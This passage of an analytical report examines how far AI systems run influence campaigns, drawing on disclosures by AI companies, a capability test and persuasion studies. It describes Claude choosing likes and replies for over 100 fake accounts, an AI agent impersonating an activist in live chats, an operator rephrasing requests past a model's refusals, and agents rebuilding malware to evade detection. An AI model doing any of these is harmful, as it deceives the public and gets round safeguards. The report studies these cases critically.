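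According to another Associated Press report, in The Independent, French officials described viral posts with manipulated pictures of wreckage, AI-generated content and video-game scenes presented as combat. French researchers counted more than 1,000 accounts, created as the fighting began, that promoted Chinese technology as superior. The French military could not link the online campaign directly to the Chinese government, but French intelligence said that Chinese defence attachés had made the same case in meetings abroad.

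The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2025, writing that China had started the campaign. It said Beijing had used fake accounts and AI images of wreckage to promote another Chinese jet, the J-35, according to IANS's *China behind disinformation campaign after Operation Sindoor*. The commission later corrected these claims in its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025), writing that China "actively participated" in the campaign, changing the jet to the J-10, and citing mislabelled photographs and video-game clips as evidence. The corrected passages do not mention fake accounts or AI images. China's foreign ministry had called the original report false.

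The use of false images is well documented, but China's exact role is still disputed. The claim that AI played a part now rests mainly on the French account. If Chinese officials did take part, the campaign fits the definition of FIMI, and it also served a commercial rival of Dassault. Published reports give the number of new accounts but not the size of their audience.

The evidence of a lost sale is mixed. Chinese embassy officials reportedly tried and failed to persuade Indonesia to stop buying Rafales, according to the commission. In October, however, Indonesia confirmed it was buying 42 J-10s. Its defence ministry had earlier said it would consider reports of the jet's performance in the conflict, and the commission thinks some of those reports may have come from the campaign. But a real victory over a Rafale would interest a buyer even without any fake pictures, and the J-10 order did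 not replace the Rafale order. In November, Ukraine signed a letter of intent for up to 100 Rafales, so the damage to the aircraft's reputation did not deter every prospective buyer.

### Do executives make worse decisions?

Jiménez Soler's main argument is that companies with worse information make worse strategic decisions. This seems almost obvious, but he gives no data for it in his statement. The best direct evidence comes from individual frauds. In one, criminals posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm on WhatsApp tricked its chief executive into transferring $36.3 million for a fake acquisition, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026).

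Such attempts may be common. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) covers a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident within a year. A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. However, the incidents are only suspected, and paying a criminal is a different kind of decision from choosing where to build a factory. Executives also sometimes see through the deception, as Baay did at Touchstone.

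The Cracker Barrel case comes closer to a strategic decision. Its managers dropped a redesign during a backlash that bots had probably inflated. They thanked guests for "sharing your voices", though some of those voices may not have been guests. But the managers also faced pressure from real customers, a hostile investor and the president of the United States, so they might well have dropped the redesign without any bots. It also isn't clear that the decision was bad.

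Poor information does harm only when it changes what a company does. Suppose a firm will abandon a project if more than half of local residents oppose it. True opposition is 30%, but fake accounts make it look like 45%. The firm has worse information but makes the same choice. If the fake accounts push the apparent figure to 55%, the firm abandons a project it should have kept.

Researchers could test the claim properly by giving managers the same business problem, adding manipulated material to the files of a randomly chosen half, and comparing their choices and results. The experiment should also include managers who are warned about bots, because they could make the opposite mistake of dismissing posts by real people. For example, a board told that 44.5% of the angry posts are automated may decide to ignore the rest as well.

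## How far are these campaigns run by AI agents?

People still run most of the influence campaigns that AI companies have exposed. They decide whom to target and what to argue, and they use AI to write, translate and program. In one case, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, an AI model chose when more than 100 fake accounts would like, share or comment on other people's posts. Later campaigns have involved more accounts or more automation, but the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show a model running a whole campaign by itself. Across is therefore about right that AI has only begun to coordinate campaigns autonomously. Anthropic and Microsoft disagree less than Across suggests, because Anthropic was describing an influence campaign and Microsoft was mostly describing hacking.

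### A scale of automation

"Run by AI" can mean very different things, depending on which decisions people have handed over. The table separates four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted writing | Drafts, translates or edits posts | Choose the topic and publish the posts | Chatbot requests that match published posts |
| Scripted automation | Produces text in batches, which ordinary software publishes | Write the program and set the timetable | The program itself, or batches of constant size at planned times |
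| Autonomous orchestration | Chooses which account likes, shares or replies, and when | Set the aims and build the system | Logs in which the model's choices lead straight to actions, with no one approving them |
| Campaign autonomy | Plans the campaign, checks the results and changes the plan | Give the overall aim | Logs in which the model changes its message or targets without new instructions |

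Suppose an attacker wants customers to think that a bank is about to fail. With assisted writing, the attacker asks a chatbot for twenty worried comments and posts them by hand. With scripted automation, a program requests twenty comments every morning and publishes them at set times, regardless of what happened overnight. With autonomous orchestration, a model reads a real customer's complaint about a cash machine and picks one fake account to reply and another to like it. With campaign autonomy, the model detects that complaints about fees get more replies than rumours of insolvency, and changes the message without human approval.

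These levels are hard to tell apart from outside. If 100 accounts each see 50 posts a day, that makes 5,000 decisions about whether to like, share, reply or do nothing. At ten seconds each, the decisions take almost 14 hours, so two employees could make them in a day and leave much the same trail as a model. A fixed script is easier to spot because it might like every post with a certain hashtag, including sarcastic ones. Firm evidence of autonomous orchestration therefore usually has to come from an AI company's logs or the operator's own files.

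A campaign can also mix levels. For example, a model might write a detailed plan that people carry out by hand, so the AI does advanced work but controls no accounts. At the other extreme, many agents control accounts and coordinate with one another, which researchers call an AI swarm. To prove that a swarm was involved, an investigator would need the agents' messages to one another as well as their posts.

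### The case from April 2025

According to Morales, the Across study calls this the only documented case of a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) autonomously deciding the social interactions of more than 100 accounts.

The original account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (23 April 2025), describes a commercial operation that sold political influence to several clients. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. When another user posted, Anthropic's model Claude determined whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, in line with the client's political objectives. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, helped keep the personas consistent, and wrote instructions for image generators.

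Anthropic did not name the clients, but said they were all outside the United States. The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic had identified at least four campaigns. Their themes included energy security for European audiences, cultural identity for Iranian ones, support for Albanian figures, and development projects and politicians in Kenya. The accounts also promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed that any state was involved.

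People still made the main decisions. The operator took on the clients, kept a separate set of narratives for each, and built the system that connected Claude to the accounts. According to The Hacker News, the operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

This explains why Across reportedly wrote that the model decided "autonomously", while Anthropic wrote that users were starting to orchestrate such systems "semi-autonomously". Claude chose the individual likes and replies, but from a short list of options and for purposes that someone else had set. On the scale above, that is autonomous orchestration, well short of campaign autonomy.

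The effect on real people is much less clear. Anthropic says the operation "engaged" with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, but a bot engages with an account just by liking a photograph, even if the owner never notices. Twenty thousand such contacts would be only about 200 per bot. Nothing the bots posted went viral, and the operator seems to have intended this, aiming for long-term contact and moderate political views instead of sudden popularity.

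Anthropic's announcement doesn't state how many real users replied, how often a person overruled Claude, or whether any client got what it paid for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the case some outside support by linking the operation to "A2Z", an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. So the actor was real and had already moved from one AI company's model to another's. But OpenAI's evidence concerns the actor's identity, not what Claude decided. The case is well documented, but Across goes too far in calling it "verifiable", because only Anthropic has the logs of Claude's decisions.

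### What Microsoft had not seen

Microsoft wrote in *AI as tradecraft*, which its threat intelligence team published on 6 March 2026, that it "has not yet observed large-scale use of agentic AI by threat actors". It attributed this mostly to problems with reliability and operations. It described agentic AI as systems that pursue an objective over time, plan steps, use tools, evaluate the results and adapt without continuous human prompting.

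The sentence refers to threat actors in general, but the article is about cyberattacks. Its examples include fraudulent e-mails, malicious software, the sorting of stolen data, and North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. The article mentions influence operations only briefly, as one possible future use of a technique for biasing AI assistants, so the sentence is not a finding about fake accounts on social media.

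In the same article, Microsoft did report that a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet had used agentic tools to prepare its lures from start to finish, including creating fake company websites. It described this kind of activity as early experimentation. A month later, Microsoft wrote in *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) that a human was typically still in the loop and that fully autonomous or agentic AI was not typically running campaigns, by which it again meant cyberattacks.

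### Do the AI companies really disagree?

The two statements that Morales cites are compatible, although Across describes them as a disagreement. One operation with 100 accounts can exist without large-scale use. The statements also concern different activities and were made nearly a year apart.

There is a better case that the two companies disagree about hacking, where Anthropic makes a considerably stronger claim than Microsoft. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), AI carried out or orchestrated the attack. In some, groups of agents broke into several victims' systems at once and worked for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic had documented autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated.

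Even here, both companies could be right. The two reports are half a year apart, which is a long time in this field. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, and warned that they were not typical misuse, while Microsoft was generalising about all the activity it tracks. Agentic attacks could easily be common among Anthropic's cases and rare among all attacks.

None of this shows that influence campaigns have become equally autonomous. Hacking probably suits agents better because its results are easy to check, such as whether a password works. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose agents monitored whether security products had detected its software and, if they had, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. An agent trying to damage a company's reputation has no such clear signal. A post with many replies may have persuaded readers or annoyed them,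 and any effect on sales could take months to appear.

Different definitions explain some of the apparent disagreement. Microsoft defines an agentic system as one that pursues an objective over time and adapts to the outcome. The April 2025 operation might not qualify if its software simply asked Claude about one post at a time. Anthropic could reasonably call that orchestration and Microsoft could reasonably call it ordinary automation, even if they agreed on what happened.

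What each company can see probably matters more. Anthropic may see an operation while the operators are still planning it and writing the material, but once the campaign is live, it depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. A social media platform usually sees the posts and the accounts but not the instructions behind them. Microsoft can see attacks on its customers' e-mail and computers well, but that only helps a little in finding a network of fake accounts on X.

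From late 2025, apparently fake X accounts attacked OpenAI by falsely claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), none of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them by their behaviour to a larger network, which included accounts that had posted text written by ChatGPT. But OpenAI could not tell from its own records whether the false claims came from another company's model, a person or a simple script.

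Some operators may be invisible to every AI company, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it. OpenAI noted that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. Anyone who wanted a model to control thousands of accounts around the clock would have good reason to do the same. The number of documented cases is therefore a minimum, and the undocumented cases could include the most automated.

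The disagreement Across describes comes mainly from differences in subject and in what each side can see, and partly from different definitions. The sides may also disagree about how common agentic hacking is, but the companies would have to publish figures for comparable periods to settle that.

### Is it still the only documented case?

Most later cases are less autonomous than the one from April 2025. In its 2025 report, OpenAI found that threat actors were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again described actors who typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

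The campaigns that OpenAI exposed later in 2026 fit this description. One was about American data centres. Its operators were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. According to OpenAI, they asked ChatGPT for comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They were using ChatGPT to help them write and were moving towards scripted automation, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT chose what each fake account did.

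In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community. The operators asked ChatGPT for posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Here too, people seem to have run the campaign and used AI to help with the writing.

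The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report pose the more serious challenge to Across's claim. In three of them, Russian and Iranian operators used Claude largely as an editor, writer or planner. The Iranian operators, for example, had it write manuals and timing schemes for campaigns that people would carry out. The table lists the other six, with the highest level of automation that Anthropic's description clearly supports for each.

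| Operation | Reported size | Highest level clearly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Scripted automation |
| Network run by a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and 320 X accounts | Scripted automation |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Scripted automation |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts | Assisted writing |
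| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Assisted writing |
| Iranian opposition network | Number of accounts not given | Scripted automation, and possibly orchestration |

The Bangladesh operation shows that a campaign can be highly automated without giving the AI much autonomy. One man's program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude in each batch. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them for YouTube well in advance. The reported totals of 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions are consistent with about 100 identical batches. Anthropic called the operation semi-autonomous because it needed little human attention once it was running. But Claude did not decide when to publish or how to respond to viewers, so "semi-autonomous" means something quite different here than it did when applied to the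 bots of April 2025.

The Malaysian platform is a closer match, at least in size. An Istanbul technology company sold it as a tool for political operations, and Claude helped build and run its network of about 1,000 accounts. Customers could set the number of artificial views a politician would receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. If a person sets the number and software delivers it, this is large-scale scripted automation. Anthropic does not say whether Claude also chose what individual accounts did.

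The Iranian opposition network, which Anthropic linked to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization, may have gone furthest in handing conversations over to AI. The operators gave a shared AI agent about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it to imitate him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. The agent kept long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. A separate automated system ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated posting schedules.

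That is more personal, and arguably more deceptive, than a bot that likes a stranger's post. But humans still had a good deal of control. A committee approved material, and reviewers corrected it before it went to managers. Anthropic did not say whether someone approved each message in the live conversations, or how many Instagram accounts the agent controlled.

Across's narrowly worded claim probably still held in November 2026. None of Anthropic's nine later cases clearly involves a model that chose the likes and replies of more than 100 accounts. But a single such case from Google, Meta or an independent researcher would disprove the claim. The threshold of 100 accounts is also arbitrary. An agent that talks to a chief executive while impersonating a trusted adviser could be more dangerous to a company than 100 bots that like posts.

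None of the nine operations had a private company as its main target. This does little to settle the dispute over the 85%, since Anthropic selected the cases and paid particular attention to politics. But operators can easily use the same methods in business. The Kenyan operator used the same template to promote retail brands under a marketing name, and the French agency did ordinary advertising work alongside its political work. A firm that can make a minister look popular could presumably also make a competitor's product look unpopular.

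### Can a model run a campaign on its own?

Real cases show only what operators have tried and what companies have caught. Anthropic has also tested directly whether a model could run an influence campaign, using Claude Mythos Preview, which is more powerful than any model operators used in the nine influence cases. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model, summarises the test. The testers ran two scenarios and measured how many of 70 success criteria the model met in each.

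The fully trained model refused from the start in both scenarios and completed almost nothing. Those refusals show its willingness, not its ability, so the assessment of its abilities must rest on versions without the same safety training. From those versions, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. On its own, it could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate the delivery of content, or deceive people at scale. Independent evaluators supported this assessment.

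The result may seem odd, since an older and weaker Claude model had already helped to run more than 100 accounts. In that case, though, the operator's software probably did most of the managing. It kept the personas organized and carried out the actions, while Claude answered a narrow question about what a persona should do next. Answering that question many times is a very different task from running a whole campaign.

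The refusals are only partly reassuring. Operators can break a campaign into harmless-looking tasks, rephrase a request, or use a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that in the Malaysian case, Claude refused some requests, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The tested model also dates from early 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger ones.

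A checklist of 70 criteria also cannot predict success on a real platform, where moderators remove accounts and most users ignore strangers. Similarly, simulations of AI swarms can show whether agents coordinate, but those that also use language models as the audience can't show how people would respond.

Reliability, the obstacle that Microsoft emphasised, could improve quickly. Suppose a campaign requires 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete all 20 without a mistake in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the figure rises to 82%. A fairly small improvement on each step could therefore make long campaigns practical without constant supervision.

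How closely an operator needs to supervise AI agents also depends on how damaging a mistake would be. Most readers will scroll past a fake customer's clumsy joke about a bank, but an account that accidentally publishes its instructions can expose the whole network and perhaps the client who paid for it. An operator might sensibly let a model choose which posts to like while a person still approves anything that could reveal who is behind the campaign.

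## Has AI made the campaigns more effective, or only cheaper?

AI has helped operators produce far more material, but there is little evidence that it has made their campaigns more effective. Much of the AI content that EU analysts recorded in 2025 drew few readers. At one Russian-linked site studied in detail, the articles were no more persuasive after the operators adopted AI. This supports Across's second pattern, that the economics have changed more than the proven effectiveness. However, experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that when people agree to talk to an AI model, it can change their opinions more than skilled humans can. Across's fifth pattern, that the main harm may be to the information system as a whole, is plausible but has been measured much less.

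### Why more posts need not mean more influence

A campaign's output is the number of posts, articles or videos it publishes, and its reach is the number of people who see them. Persuasion is a change in what those people believe. The effect on behaviour is a change in what they do, such as selling shares or joining a boycott. If each view comes from a different person, the four are linked like this:

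people who act = posts × views per post × share of viewers persuaded × share of those who act

A tenfold rise in output therefore changes nothing if the same audience is spread over ten times as many posts, as in this invented example:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Views per post | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viewers persuaded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Persuaded viewers who act | 10% | 10% |
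| People who act | 100 | 100 |

The operator could also have kept to 1,000 posts and saved most of the cost of writing them. In that case, AI would have made the campaign cheaper without making it more effective.

Volume can still help, because an operator may need only one post to go viral. If each post has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, 1,000 posts give the operator about a 1% chance of at least one viral post, while 10,000 give nearly 10%.

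### Where the 3,749 content farms come from

Morales cites 3,749 content farms identified by NewsGuard, along with the Pravda network's articles, as evidence of industrial-scale output. A content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of cheap, often AI-written text with little or no human editing. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) published NewsGuard's first count, 49 sites, on 1 May 2023. By 17 March 2026, the company's running tally, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), had reached 3,006.

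The 3,749 figure probably comes from a later update. NewsGuard (2026) put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, which would have taken the total past 3,749 in about May. If that growth had continued, the total would have been between 5,400 and 7,000 by the time the Across study appeared.

NewsGuard finds the sites with AI-detection software from Pangram Labs. The software flags news sites where AI seems to have produced a substantial part of the content, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove the false positives. A site counts only if it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. For the tracker, there must also be strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as articles that still contain a chatbot's error messages.

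Some of the growth since 2023 must come from better detection. *The rise of AI-generated news websites* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) reports that the analysts searched that year for phrases chatbots commonly produce, a method that misses operators who delete them. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, about five times NewsGuard's March total for 16 languages.

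Most content farms may have nothing to do with influence campaigns. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers. Some of the rest may belong to other hostile networks, but many exist to earn money from advertising.

Such sites can hurt a company even when their owners only want clicks. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands, which were therefore helping to fund a false story about another company. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

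### How much has the use of AI really grown?

The EEAS found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 (27%), up 259% from 41 incidents in 2024. It counts any incident that used AI tools to produce or distribute content, so one with a single AI-made picture could count the same as one with a thousand AI-written articles.

Wider monitoring could explain this rise without any change in the attackers' habits, but the monitoring would have to have expanded a lot in one year. If AI had already featured in 27% of incidents in 2024, the 41 AI cases that year would imply a total of only about 151 incidents, and the EEAS would have had to record 3.6 times as many in 2025.

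Better detection is harder to rule out. If the true number of AI incidents stayed the same, the analysts must have missed at least 106 of 147 in 2024, or 72%. That seems unlikely for crude videos, which ordinary viewers can recognise as fake, but quite possible for text, because a competent AI translation leaves no obvious trace. The analysts may also have started to look for AI more carefully once it became a priority.

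The rise is probably real, but it could be well below 259%. It fits what fact-checkers report. *What's the harm?* (O'Leary, 2026), an article for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes AI-made false content as a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate.

### Who sees the material?

Much of the AI content in the 2025 incidents was poor, and few real users engaged with it. According to the EEAS, operators put quantity before quality and aimed for a constant presence rather than a carefully chosen audience. Average viewers could easily tell that the AI videos from Storm-1516 and Overload, another Russian operation, were fake, and the videos had little impact. Storm-1516 was also behind the 358 content farms, so having many outlets evidently did not guarantee it an audience.

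An older Russian campaign, Doppelganger, had the same difficulty. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future told CyberScoop that many accounts were posting the campaign's articles but each post got "a handful or so of views". As a counterexample, the CyberScoop article cites a Microsoft report that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda had drawn more engagement from real users.

Some AI fakes do reach large audiences. According to O'Leary, Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered false content that people had seen tens of millions of times. This is compatible with the EEAS finding because fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that are already spreading, while the EEAS records operations whether or not anyone notices them. A few viral videos could also account for most of the views, so the average is a poor guide to a typical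 item.

A trusted outlet may matter more than good text. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys legitimate news sites and fills them with AI content. By its owners' own count, the sites get 50 million page views a month. The business is commercial, but an attacker could copy its method. An established site already has readers and a reputation, which a new content farm has to build.

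### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on persuasion in a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators began using AI around 20 September 2023. Until then, they copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, they used a GPT-3 model from OpenAI to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. Researchers could date the change because some articles accidentally included the model's notes on its instructions.

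For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the operators adopted AI was 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had slowed down in the two months before adopting it, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns, crime and international news.

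To test persuasion, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. They analysed 880 people's ratings of how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. People who read an article from either period agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed between the two periods by about 1% of the scale, which could also be due to chance.

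So the operators more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of quality and no gain in persuasion per article, which is almost exactly what Across's second pattern describes. The lower costs in that pattern are still inferred, though, because Wack and colleagues could not see what the operators spent. They also could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

The comparison favors the old method in one respect, because experienced writers at other outlets wrote the copied articles. Matching them is a fairly high standard for a 2023 model, and a newer model might do better. The survey also didn't measure reach, because the researchers paid people to read articles that most Americans would never have come across.

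The extra articles may have helped indirectly. DC Weekly's most important stories were carefully invented, mainly about corruption in Ukraine, and the AI-written news around them made the site look genuine. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated one false story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A test of single articles cannot measure how much the surrounding material helped that story spread.

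### What happens when people talk to an AI model

AI models have shown their strongest effects in conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 3 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

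The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts, or things that looked like facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But lying did not seem to make the models persuasive, since another model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told only to provide information.

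Three studies from 2026 compare AI with human persuaders or measure what people do:

- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.
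- Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions.
- Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

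The debaters lost to the AI because it wrote longer replies and wrote them faster. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. AI-written comments under news stories are usually short, so they lack much of the advantage the AI had in these experiments.

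The petition study is the most relevant to companies because it measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and companies are harmed when people boycott them or sell their shares. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Supplying information worked best on attitudes and worst on signing. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If this carries over to business, an attacker who wants a boycott may do better to stir up a company's existing critics than to convert its satisfied customers. None of these studies tested this, and signing a petition is much easier than giving up a favourite restaurant or selling an investment.

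### From a paid conversation to a post in a feed

None of these effect sizes applies directly to a fake account on social media. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and gave the model several minutes of attention. A user who scrolls past a post may give it a second or two, sees competing posts right before and after it, and can leave at any time. Most of the measurements were also taken right after the conversation, when the effect is largest.

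Suppose an operator's accounts approach 100,000 people and one in 1,000 agrees to a full conversation. If the effect matches the 20 percentage points Chen and colleagues measured, about 20 people end up with a view they would not otherwise have held. That could decide a vote in a small town or at a board meeting, but it would hardly affect a national brand. The result depends almost entirely on how many people agree to talk, which the experiments cannot show. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call participation a critical bottleneck.

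Seeing content in a real feed may change people's opinions very little. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a paper on how to run experiments on social media, cites a study that found resharing spreads political news further without measurably changing what people think. The study covered political news in general, not fake accounts, but it is a reason not to treat exposure as persuasion.

The best argument that AI has made the campaigns more effective is repetition. People become more likely to believe a claim when they see it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses how operators could exploit this by having AI reword one message many times. A single post might have almost no effect, and the fiftieth version of the claim might have slightly more. Experiments that show people only one article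 would not detect this.

Operators are also moving towards live conversation, the format that works best in the laboratory. The Iranian opposition network that Anthropic exposed in September 2026 already used an AI agent for live political conversations with an activist's contacts, who had a reason to reply because they thought they knew him. Such operators don't need the largest models either. In the 2025 experiments, extra training for persuasion made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Evidence from 2023 that AI only made propaganda cheaper could therefore soon be out of date.

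### Can anyone measure harm to the whole system?

According to Antena 3 Noticias, the fifth pattern Across identifies is that the information system becomes saturated and loses legitimacy. To test this, researchers would have to break it into narrower claims about trust, how much effort checking takes, and how people treat real evidence.

The claim about trust is that people who see a lot of fake material become less willing to believe true material. An experiment could test this by showing one group a feed with many AI fakes and another group a feed with few, then asking both about the same accurate stories. It would need to measure belief in true stories separately, because the gap between belief in true and false stories can stay the same while trust falls. Suppose people at first believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, and after seeing many fakes they believe 50% and 10%.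 They now reject half of the true headlines, up from 30%, but the gap is still 40 points, and the drop in belief in false headlines would look like an improvement on its own.

The DC Weekly case is only a partial test. Wack and colleagues found that the switch to AI did not change how credible readers thought the site was. They did not study whether readers lost trust in honest newspapers.

Checking costs are easier to define. If a newsroom or a company's press office receives T true reports and F false ones, and each takes c minutes to check, the cost of every true report it can use is:

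c × (1 + F / T)

If each check takes ten minutes and staff receive 100 true reports and 10 false ones, they spend 11 minutes per usable report. If the number of false reports rises to 100, that time rises to 20 minutes, even if the staff never make a mistake. Better detection software would reduce the time per check and could cancel out the increase.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this burden is growing. NewsGuard often finds dozens of new content farms a day and still needs people to review the software's results. Fact-checkers are spending a growing share of their work on AI fakes, although these may be replacing older kinds of fake rather than adding to them. Neither set of figures shows how long a check takes now compared with a few years ago, which would settle the question.

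The third claim is that people will dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers often call the benefit to wrongdoers the liar's dividend. To test the claim, an experimenter could show participants the same authentic video of a factory spilling waste, tell a random half that the company says AI made it, and compare how many in each half believe the video. The experimenter could also compare the denial's effect on people who have and have not recently seen many deepfakes, to see whether AI makes the denial more convincing.

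Some of this disbelief would be reasonable. Someone who cannot tell real videos from fake ones, and knows that 5% are fake, should be 95% confident that any given video is real. If the share of fakes rises to 40%, that confidence should fall to 60%. Even this reasonable doubt will make it harder for a company to clear its name with a genuine video, and will make denial easier for a company with something to hide.

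People who warn about these harms often don't measure them. The EEAS, for example, states that operators who repeatedly expose users to emotional AI images "amplify cognitive chaos" and erode trust, but it supports this with a count of incidents, not a measure of trust. The claim is also hard to reconcile with its finding that few real users engage with the material, since content that hardly anyone sees cannot do much to change how people feel about the news.

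People may still lose trust because they hear about fakes, even if they rarely see one. In that case, news coverage and official warnings would cause part of the damage, as would a study in which executives read that they are the main target. A survey that only recorded falling trust could not separate these causes from each other or from ordinary ones, such as a newspaper's own mistakes. Researchers would need to vary exposure to the fakes and exposure to the warnings independently to see which makes people doubt a true story.

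## Can a campaign change what chatbots say?

A campaign can get a false claim into chatbots' answers, most easily when few reliable pages cover the subject. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Audits have found chatbots repeating Russian claims in 5% to about 70% of answers, and the range is wide largely because the auditors asked different kinds of question. Leaked plans show that at least one Russian organisation wants to influence chatbots, which partly supports Across's third pattern, a shift in target from people to AI models. But the best-known suspect, the Pravda network, seems to supply very few of the sources chatbots cite. The audits are about wars and politics, so they are only indirect evidence about companies.

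### Two routes into an answer

Planted text can get into an answer through the model's training data or through a live web search.

To train a model, a developer collects a vast number of web pages, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and adjusts the model until it predicts the remaining text well. If a false claim gets through the filters and appears often enough, the model may reproduce it without indicating its source. The attacker has to wait for the next model, and the developer can't easily remove the claim after training.

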